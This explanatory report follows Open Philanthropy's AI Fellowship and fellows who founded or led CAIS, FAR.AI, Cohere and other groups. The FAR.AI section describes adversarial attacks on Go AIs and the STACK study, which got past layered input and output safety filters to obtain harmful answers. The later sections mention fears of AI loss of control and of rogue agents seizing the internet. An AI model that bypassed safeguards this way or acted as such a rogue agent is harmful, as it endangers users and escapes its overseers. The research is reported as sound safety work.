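# Open Philanthropy AI Fellows who went on to found or lead organizations

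## What the fellowship was and who received it

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for doctoral study in machine learning. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, ran the programme and named 41 fellows in five yearly classes from 2018 to 2022. Several fellows later founded or led organizations, including the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the companies Cohere, Guide Labs and AISLE. The US government picked another to run its AI testing centre.

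### The funder and its reasons

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), less than a year before it named its first fellows. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported at the time that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and had started working on AI safety in 2015.

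On the programme's web page, *AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy justified paying for PhDs by arguing that AI could change civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It thought the change would most likely be good for people, but it worried about a global catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. It also thought that researchers working now could affect the likelihood of these outcomes, and that supporting talented young researchers was among the best ways to do so.

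Each fellow received a stipend of $40,000 a year, $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs, and full tuition and fees. Support lasted through the fifth year of the PhD and could be renewed after that. Fellows could move their funding to another university, pause it during an internship or change their research topic, and the funder claimed no control over their intellectual property. It also promised to do its best to keep supporting fellows who wanted to continue their research outside academia. That promise is relevant here because several fellows went on to start companies and nonprofits.

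In return for its support, Open Philanthropy mostly asked fellows to use their judgment. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, it gave them a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable and to act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve outcomes from AI. Besides supporting individuals, it aimed to foster a community of researchers with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence", and it planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year. Open Philanthropy repeated that plan for each class up to 2021. Its 2022 announcement dropped the plan but kept the community aim. Founding an organization was never a stated goal, but the broad mandate did not rule it out.

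### From any AI topic to catastrophic risk

The programme was at first open to AI students generally, not just safety specialists. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) carried a call for students interested in any research topic within AI. When a participant in an online discussion described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, Catherine, who worked on the funder's technical AI grants, replied that they mostly were not. The participant answered that the justification for the funding must then be quite different. It was, at least in part. The funder was betting that strong machine learning researchers who took the long-term effects of AI seriously would find useful things to do. It had separate funding for students already committed to safety. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave two AI researchers scholarships outside the fellowship, totalling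 about $159,000, expressly to help the field of technical AI safety grow.

The aim later narrowed. On the programme page as it now stands, Open Philanthropy seeks students whose research would lower the chance of a worldwide catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Its sample topics centre on AI alignment, the problem of building systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended, even when those systems far outstrip their designers in ability. The examples fall under three headings:

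- Reward learning covers ways for a system to learn a goal from people's actions or feedback, where the goal is too complex to write down. A system told only to maximize the money in a bank account, to use the funder's example, might commit crimes to do it.
- Reliability means good behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, including inputs that an attacker has designed to cause errors.
- Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model, so that people can tell why it gives the answers it gives.

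The short profiles published with each class show a similar shift. No 2018 profile describes the fellow's research in terms of aligning AI, and only one does in each of the next three classes. In 2022, seven of the eleven do. The best-known founders come mainly from the earlier, broader classes. Aidan Gomez (later of Cohere), Julius Adebayo (Guide Labs) and Pratyusha Kalluri, who went into activism, were 2019 fellows. Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) and Stanislav Fort (AISLE) were 2020 fellows.

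### Selection and the five classes

Applicants sent a two-page research statement, a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. In the programme's later period, two of the funder's staff, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, read the statements along with a few outside machine learning researchers. They told applicants that they could learn more from a person's motives and reasoning than from immediate research plans. A student could therefore win a place either by proposing a plan the funder thought directly valuable or by reasoning carefully about how the work related to the risks.

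The table lists every fellow by class. The amounts are the funder's estimates of the cost over five years. The acceptance rates are calculated from the funder's applicant numbers, where it gave them. A rate is marked "under" if the funder said only that it had "more than" a certain number of applicants.

| Class | Fellows | Amount | Applicants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (7) | Aditi Raghunathan, Chris Maddison, Felix Berkenkamp, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Noam Brown, Ruth Fong | $1,245,000 | more than 180 | under 3.9% |
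| 2019 (8) | Aidan Gomez, Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo, Lydia T. Liu, Max Simchowitz, Pratyusha Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti, Smitha Milli | $2,325,000 | more than 175 | under 4.6% |
| 2020 (10) | Alex Tamkin, Clare Lyle, Cody Coleman, Dami Choi, Dan Hendrycks, Ethan Perez, Frances Ding, Leqi Liu, Peter Henderson, Stanislav Fort | $2,300,000 | more than 380 | under 2.7% |
| 2021 (5) | Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan, Tan Zhi-Xuan | $1,000,000 | 397 | 1.3% |
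| 2022 (11) | Adam Gleave, Cassidy Laidlaw, Cynthia Chen, Daniel Kunin, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Lauro Langosco, Maksym Andriushchenko, Qian Huang, Usman Anwar, Zhijing Jin | $1,840,000 | not stated | unknown |

Competition grew as the programme became known. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* reports more than 175 applicants, and the next year there were more than 380. Across the four classes with known applicant numbers, 30 people won places from at least 1,132 applications, a success rate of less than 3%.

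The five amounts in Open Philanthropy's grants list add up to $8,710,000, or about $212,000 per fellow. That is less than five years of stipend and research money, which come to $250,000 before tuition. One reason is that many fellows were well into their doctorates when they won and had fewer years left to fund. Gleave, for example, was already in his fifth year.

### Discrepancies in the record

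Some of the published figures differ. For 2018, Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1,135,000, $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's own figure. The lower number seems to be the original one, since the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* also put the total at about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy had warned that tuition and exchange rates made its sums uncertain, so it may have revised the figure upward later.

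The two funders' records also disagree about 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives a total of four fellows and a cost of $1,000,000 but profiles five people, while Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1,300,000. The $300,000 difference is roughly the cost of one fellowship. Perhaps one award fell through after the announcement, and Open Philanthropy corrected the headcount and the sum but left the fifth profile in place. That would explain the mismatch if Good Ventures kept the older number, as it seems to have done for 2018, but neither funder explains the change. This report counts all five people as fellows because the class page names them. Using Good Ventures' 2021 figure instead of Open Philanthropy's would make the programme's total about $9.0 million. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* gives the same sum as Open Philanthropy, and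 the two funders' figures also match for 2020 and 2022.

Open Philanthropy split the funding for five of the 2022 fellows (Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Anwar and Jin) equally with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* mistakenly lists the five as "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows", after the donor behind the institute's grants. Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, lists all five among the institute's PhD fellows and names someone else as its only postdoctoral fellow. Another 2022 fellow, Laidlaw, deferred his fellowship until 2023, so his funding began a year after the last class was announced.

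### How the programme ended

*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021) invited applications by 29 October 2021 for what turned out to be the final class. Open Philanthropy later added an undated notice to the programme page saying that it would take no new applications that year and that the fellowship was "on pause until further notice". The notice gives no reason, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have explained the decision publicly elsewhere.

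One possible cause is money. A forum post copied on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes a "soft pause" that Open Philanthropy placed in November 2022 on new commitments to projects meant to protect the long-term future. The post attributes the higher bar for grants partly to a fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. But the calls for the previous two classes had gone out in October, so applications for a 2023 class would normally have opened a month before the pause. No public document shows whether the two decisions had a common cause or the timing was a coincidence.

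The funder did not name a successor either. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the page for another closed programme, refers would-be applicants to its funding for career development and transition. The AI Fellowship's page has no such referral, although applicants to the fellowship had been automatically considered for the funder's separate early-career grants. The funder still pays for people to enter the field by other routes. Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter — December 2025*, advertised fellowships, scholarships and career funding. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* records a 2025 grant of about $2.3 million for two research fellowships on AI risk run by another organization. When Open Philanthropy handed its support for university AI safety groups to an outside body, it said it generally wanted to move small grant programmes elsewhere when it could. The closest match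 to the AI Fellowship's funding is the Future of Life Institute's *PhD Fellows* programme, which has the same $40,000 stipend and $10,000 research fund, but the institute has paused it.

The funder also seems never to have published an evaluation of what the fellowship achieved. It did plan to make impact evaluation in general a major priority in 2019, as Milan_Griffes (2019) relayed in *Open Phil's 2019 progress & plans update*. Outside researchers have not evaluated the fellowship either. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* traces more than 600 participants and alumni of nine other fellowships.

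### Founders, heads and the selection effect

Without an evaluation, any judgment of the programme has to start from its fellows' later careers, which this report describes using three terms. A founder started an organization, alone or with others, whether or not they still run it. A head has overall charge of an organization, for example as chief executive or director. One person can be both founder and head. A group leader directs a team or laboratory inside a larger company or university, so a professor with a laboratory is a group leader, however well known the laboratory.

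A list of successful fellows does not show that the fellowship made them successful, because a programme can pick people who would have done well anyway. This is called a selection effect. Suppose 100 students apply and the funder picks the 5 strongest. Without the fellowship, each of those 5 would have a 40% chance of founding an organization, and each of the other 95 would have a 4% chance. Even if the fellowship has no effect, about 2 of the 5 fellows and about 4 of the other 95 students will become founders, so fellows will appear ten times as likely to found an organization.

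A better comparison would be between the fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 40% of the fellows and 30% of those applicants became founders, the fellowship might account for about ten percentage points of the fellows' rate, and probably somewhat less, since the rejected applicants were presumably a little weaker to begin with. Open Philanthropy has not published the names of the applicants it rejected, so outsiders cannot make this comparison. Asking the fellows how much the fellowship helped them is a weaker substitute. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, asks its alumni a similar question and treats their answers as subjective views, not as a controlled estimate.

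The selection effect is probably large. Brown had already built Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker, when he became a fellow, and Maddison had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. Gomez led a research group and worked at Google Brain. Of the 41 fellows, 31 were studying or about to study at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT or Oxford. Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who already had funding. Liu held a Microsoft fellowship, and Fong thanked the Rhodes Trust as well as Open Philanthropy when she won her place. Open Philanthropy also chose people partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, so a fellow who later built an organization focused on those effects may have been moving toward that work before the fellowship began.

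## Fellows who founded nonprofit and activist organizations

Three fellows started nonprofit or activist organizations. Dan Hendrycks (2020 class) co-founded the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave (2022) co-founded the research institute FAR.AI, and Pratyusha Kalluri (2019), who also goes by Ria, co-created the Radical AI Network. The three fellows have little in common politically, and each received the fellowship at a different point in their career.

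### Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks won his fellowship in 2020 and finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2022. That year, he and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. Hendrycks is its executive director. Before the fellowship, he was already known for co-inventing the GELU as an undergraduate, a mathematical function that Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models use.

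A few months into the fellowship, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) released *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44%, compared with 25% for guessing. For several years, developers reported their scores on the test whenever they released a model. In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues thank both the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy for supporting him, so the fellowship was not his only funding at the time.

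Open Philanthropy later gave his organization, CAIS, far more money than it had given him. It granted CAIS $5.16 million for general support in 2022, about $4.0 million more in 2023, and $1.4 million for a programme that brought philosophers into AI safety. Those three grants total about $10.6 million, more than the $8.7 million it committed to all five classes of AI Fellows. Companies belonging to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, were also large early backers, paying CAIS $6.5 million that year.

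In *Research Projects*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sets out an unusual rule against pursuing research that makes a model safer by making it more capable in general. CAIS reasons that developers will improve general ability anyway, so a safety group should work on what they would neglect. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) turned the rule into a test. They used ordinary benchmarks to score many models on general capability, then checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, so a developer could report progress on "safety" just by training a stronger model.

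CAIS has built its own benchmarks for dangerous abilities. One, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. It tests whether a model has knowledge that could help an attacker, and researchers also use it to check whether they have removed that knowledge.

CAIS's best-known benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, fits the organization's rule less well because it measures general ability. CAIS released it with the data company Scale AI in January 2025. It has 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The leading models at first answered fewer than a tenth correctly, partly because the organizers had screened out questions that existing models could answer. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 37% correctly. CAIS can fairly say that governments need to know how capable models are,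 but a well-known test also gives developers a target.

#### From the extinction statement to a theory of deterrence

Most people outside the field first heard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) on 30 May 2023, when it published the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). The statement is one 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such worries and to see how many others shared them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposes no policy, which helps explain why the heads of companies building AI could sign it. Critics complained that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

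Two years later, Hendrycks made a much more specific proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The paper argues that a state close to building it would threaten every rival, because the state might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. If every state knows this, none can expect to win a race, so none should try. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and model weights away from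 terrorists and building more chips at home.

The main objection is that the nuclear comparison fails, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and would bring a devastating response, whereas an AI breakthrough may be invisible from outside and sabotage might only delay it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the research institute RAND questioned the analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Arnold (2025) focused on what spies can see in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A state that watches chips and data centres could miss a rival that advances through better algorithms, or attack one that was never close. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work with imperfect information and that the alternatives are worse. Their reply is weakest on timing. A state that thinks its rival is months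 from a decisive lead has to act on whatever evidence it has, and a mistaken strike could start the war that the doctrine is meant to prevent.

#### The break with Anthropic

For several years Hendrycks worked with AI companies while also warning about them. He became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in 2023 and to Scale AI in 2024, for a token salary of one dollar from each. He has reportedly since stopped advising AI companies, and his 2026 publications are firmer evidence of a break with them.

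In *Suicidal Compassion*, published on 9 September 2026, Hendrycks attacks utilitarianism at AI companies. Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, whoever enjoys it. Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at these companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. On this view, if an AI can be happy and is easy to copy, enough happy AIs could outweigh everyone now alive. But a utilitarian may well doubt that AIs feel anything, which is a strong reason not to risk human extinction for their sake. The warning also depends on what people inside the companies privately believe, which is much harder to check than what the companies do.

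On 18 November 2026, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a criticism of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The statement says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its own pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and is trying to amass power in the name of the greater good.

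In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) initially said only that it had joined a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, that CAIS had led the effort, and the contact addresses on the statement's site belong to CAIS. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November, and the newsletter of 24 November reported more than 1,000.

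The signatories are an unusual mix. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Nate Soares, who heads an institute that fears AI will kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Peter Railton, a philosopher known for defending consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, also signed, so signing evidently does not require agreement with Hendrycks's essay. The breadth makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's grievance. It also means the signatories could hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement contains no alternative. Hendrycks is the only AI Fellow among the roughly 90 names displayed on the site.

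CAIS made three charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarized:

- Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties its safeguards to its models' abilities, by dropping its commitments to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

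The second charge concerns a change to a public document, so the dispute is mostly about how much the change matters. Outsiders could learn something about the company from its promise to stop regardless of what competitors did, because keeping that promise could mean losing ground to them.

There is more evidence on both sides of the lobbying charge. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found that a draft federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating and *Politico* had published, was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. Hashim thought the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic told The Next Web in October that it would rewrite the wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough". CAIS has a stake in this dispute, because its lobbying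 arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill that Anthropic pressed legislators to soften before giving it qualified support. In Anthropic's favor, it endorsed SB 53, the California safety law that followed in 2025. Aidan Gomez, the 2019 fellow who co-founded Cohere, also objects to large laboratories writing the rules, though he is much less worried about extinction.

Anthropic has long argued that safety research needs the most capable models, and that a careful company at the front of the field can influence its competitors and the law. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), written a month before the statement, defended AI companies against the related suspicion that their warnings are marketing. Alexander pointed out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of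 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does not answer the statement's main charge. If Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about self-improving AI, their decision to race for it needs more justification.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Hendrycks has led a campaign against the company, even though Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the AI Fellowship, was an early investor in it. This is some evidence that the fellowship money did not buy Hendrycks's loyalty.

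### Adam Gleave and FAR.AI

Gleave studies a narrower question, whether a system that performs very well on average can still fail badly when someone tries to make it fail. According to his fellowship profile, he was asking whether AIs that play a game at superhuman level have hidden failure modes. He began this work before the award. In *Adversarial Policies*, first released in 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained simulated wrestlers and footballers that beat capable opponents by moving in odd ways that confused them, sometimes just by collapsing on the ground.

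Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI, originally called the Fund for Alignment Research, in July 2022, a few months after Gleave won his fellowship. Gleave is its chief executive. Ethan Perez, a 2020 fellow, was among the researchers who announced it with him, so of the three organizations, FAR.AI comes closest to being a product of the fellowship's community. But Gleave was near the end of his doctorate and already had his research programme, so the fellowship could have done little to shape either.

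The organization's first well-known result answered the question in his profile. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, but the researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It was rewarded only for winning, so it did not need to learn to play Go well.

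Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and scattered a few doomed stones elsewhere. KataGo estimated that it was far ahead and passed, which ended the game. Human players would have removed the doomed stones and awarded KataGo the win, but the strict computer rules left them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. Go players objected, with some justification, that this was a technicality.

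The second attack was much harder to dismiss. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend it in time and loses the whole group. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although a human amateur can beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The method also worked against other top Go programs.

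The adversary trained at length against a copy of its victim, which is arguably an unrealistic amount of access. That requirement matters to someone who runs a private system and can limit queries. But once the weakness is known, a person can exploit it by hand, so restricting access protects a system only until somebody finds the first successful attack.

Defending against the attack proved difficult. Tseng, Gleave and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and each time trained a new adversary against the improved program:

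| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-built examples of the ring attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each retrain against the other | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design | 78% |

Some defences stopped the old attack, but none withstood new ones, most of which were variations on the ring. The vision transformer result suggests that the flaw is not specific to one network design. Go should be an easy case, since it has fixed rules, a clear winner and programs that play far above human level. The experiments undermine the hope that a system will become reliable just by becoming very good, though they do not prove that language models share the weakness.

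FAR.AI has since tested language models directly. In *STACK*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested systems that filter both a model's inputs and its outputs. They attacked each layer separately, then combined the attacks, and got harmful answers to 71% of a set of clearly dangerous requests. FAR.AI also runs a shared office for safety researchers in Berkeley and organizes workshops for the field. Open Philanthropy supported it from its first year with grants for research, general costs and the office. Most of the early grants were in the hundreds of thousands of dollars or less, far below what CAIS received.

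### Pratyusha Kalluri and the Radical AI Network

In her July 2020 *Nature* essay, *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power*, Kalluri objects to how most of the field, including much of AI safety, frames the problem. She argues that "fair" and "good" are so vague that almost any system can qualify. A face recognition system that works equally well on every race, for instance, would pass a fairness test and still give the police more power over the people they watch. Police, employers and hospitals use AI to make decisions about people who have little say in them, and researchers mostly work on giving those institutions more accurate information. Kalluri wants the people these systems are used on to be able to investigate, challenge and even dismantle them.

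Her question covers issues that accuracy and fairness measures miss, but it does not settle every case. A cancer-screening system may save patients' lives while giving a hospital more control over their data. Anyone weighing these effects has to decide how much each matters, which means asking again what is good.

She later looked for evidence in her own field. Kalluri and colleagues (2025), in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, also published in *Nature*, studied more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, most often their bodies or body parts. They also searched the whole collection for surveillance-related terms and found that the number of papers linked to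 patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. Authors often used the word "objects" for things that included people.

The conference published many more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s, which accounts for part of the fivefold rise. Patents show what a technology could do, and many never become products. The study also defines surveillance broadly, and analysing human bodies is useful in medicine and road safety too. Its strongest finding, from the close reading, is that using data about people is normal across the field rather than confined to a few firms.

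The Radical AI Network is harder to assess than the other two organizations. *Nature* identified Kalluri as its co-creator in 2020, about 14 months after her award in spring 2019. It is unclear whether the network existed before the award, so it cannot count as evidence that the fellowship led to a founding. The network appears to have been a loose association of researchers and activists, without the staff, budget or chief executive that CAIS and FAR.AI have. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have given it a grant. Kalluri also helped organize the Resistance AI workshop at a major machine learning conference in December 2020, and her 2025 paper still lists Stanford as her affiliation.

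Kalluri qualifies as a founder if founding an organization means bringing people together under a name for a shared purpose, but the case is weak if it means creating a body that can employ people and outlast its creators. The broader definition is fairer to activists, who often avoid formal hierarchy on principle, but it would also include reading groups and mailing lists that other fellows may have started without any record. A count of founders among the fellows should therefore list her separately.

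## Fellows who founded companies

At least five fellows founded companies. Aidan Gomez started Cohere in 2019, the year he won his fellowship, and the other four started theirs one to four years after their awards. In November 2026, Cohere bought another of the five companies, AISLE, which Stanislav Fort had co-founded.

### Aidan Gomez and Cohere

Before his fellowship, Gomez was already known for co-writing *Attention Is All You Need* as an intern at Google Brain in 2017. The paper introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. According to his fellowship profile, he was an Oxford doctoral student who led FOR.ai, a group that helped people outside the big laboratories do machine learning research, and he was looking for ways to scale networks to trillions of parameters.

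Open Philanthropy announced Gomez's award in May 2019, and he co-founded Cohere the same year. University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni* names his co-founders as Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, both former computer science students there. Zhang had already worked with Gomez on FOR.ai, which Cohere later absorbed as its research arm. The fellowship therefore had only months to influence the company's founding, and Gomez had met at least one of his co-founders without it.

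Cohere sells language models to companies and governments. Its Embed model turns documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rerank sorts search results by relevance, and Command writes text. When a bank employee asks a question, for example, Embed finds internal documents that might help, Rerank puts the best ones first, and Command writes an answer from them. North, a workplace product, adds agents that carry out tasks. Customers can run the software on their own servers, even ones with no internet connection, so sensitive data can stay in-house. Cohere calls this "sovereign AI".

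Cohere's business has moved away from the research in his profile. Customers who run a model on their own machines want one that needs few chips, and Cohere designed Command A, its main 2025 model, to run on two. Cohere also won't design its own chips, though several rivals are doing so or considering it. Riehl (2026), in *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won't get into the business of making chips*, recalls Gomez's earlier explanation that customers want to run Cohere's models on many kinds of hardware.

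#### Money and the merger with Aleph Alpha

In October 2026, Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Cohere valued itself at C$35.7 billion, while Bloomberg put the figure at US$20.5 billion. The two are consistent, because Bloomberg's figure is in US dollars and excludes the new money. Cohere's annual recurring revenue rose by over 165% in the twelve months to September. The company reported 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year before. That implies it had only about 15 a year earlier, which seems too few for a company founded in 2019, so the count may cover only certain kinds of contract.

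The Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, in stages. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return, including 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. Cohere must also keep its headquarters in the country and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

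Cohere is also merging with Aleph Alpha, a German company that used to build frontier models and now makes software to help organizations use AI. Cohere announced a signed agreement on 16 September 2026, subject to regulatory approval. The group will keep the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a reported figure of $20 billion, which is presumably the value of the combined company, not a price for Aleph Alpha. According to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), Aleph Alpha's revenue was less than €1 million in 2023, while Cohere's recurring revenue this year is $240 million. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is backing the merger with €500 million and computing power from its cloud business.

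It is unclear whether the merger has closed. On 13 November, Cohere listed Aleph Alpha among four deals it had completed in 2026. The same day, Scott (2026), in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, reported that the merger was still in its final stages and that Cohere had more than 800 employees. The merged company was expected to have 1,000, which makes Scott's account more likely.

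#### "Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?"

Gomez published his fullest statement on AI policy on 13 September 2026, in an essay on the website of Cohere. The argument goes like this:

1. Within a generation, AI will transform medicine, power grids and national infrastructure.
2. The risks are real. An AI that can find weaknesses in your own code can find them in someone else's, and attacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are getting better.
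3. AI therefore needs guardrails. People disagree about who should write them, who gets to take part and whose interests the rules protect.
4. A few dominant companies in Silicon Valley are using fear to ask for looser competition rules. They would then set both the safety standards and the pace of development for everyone else.
5. Regulators have given incumbents this kind of privilege before, with very poor results.
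6. Standards should therefore rest on scientific evidence. The essay's subtitle is "AI Needs Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel".

He supports the fifth step with two cases, the first of which is credit rating. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital firms must hold. It gave official status to three agencies and published no criteria by which others could earn it. The companies whose bonds they graded also paid them. Gomez points out that there were still only three agencies 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

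His history is broadly right, but the Commission did recognize other agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, and mergers then brought the number back to three. More competition may not have helped either. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that the established agencies' ratings became less accurate as Fitch, the smallest of the three, gained market share. An agency paid by the companies it rates has a reason to be generous, and competition strengthens that reason. For AI, this suggests that who pays the evaluators matters at least as much as how many there are.

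The second case is the European car industry. In 1985, an exemption from competition law let manufacturers control who could sell and service their cars. They had argued that modern cars were complex and people's safety depended on them, so manufacturers needed to decide who was qualified. AI companies could use the same reasoning to decide who may build or test powerful models. This case ended better than the credit-rating one, because the European Commission rewrote the rules in 2002 and gave independent garages better access to technical information. A bad exemption need not be permanent, though changing this one took 17 years, which is a very long time in AI.

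#### The case for a slowdown

The essay responded to the heads of rival laboratories. A day earlier, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) had reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for caution, amid fears that companies were racing to build powerful AI while safety measures lagged. AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Elon Musk agreed with them and that all three also called for stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight. It lists rogue AI agents seizing the internet among the dangers.

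They argue for acting together because a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not, so each might be willing to slow only if the others do too. But antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, which is why an exemption came up. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that several executives also wanted international coordination, while other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. China was hostile, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes the phrase "Cold War tactic" from its reaction.

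Gomez and the laboratory heads are partly answering different questions. His two historical cases bear on who should write the rules but don't show whether AI is advancing too fast to be safe, so both sides could be right. He also makes their proposal sound more like self-regulation than it was, since they asked for government-backed oversight. But his credit-rating example is a fair reply, because the rating agencies had government backing too. A government with little expertise of its own may end up adopting whatever the leading companies suggest.

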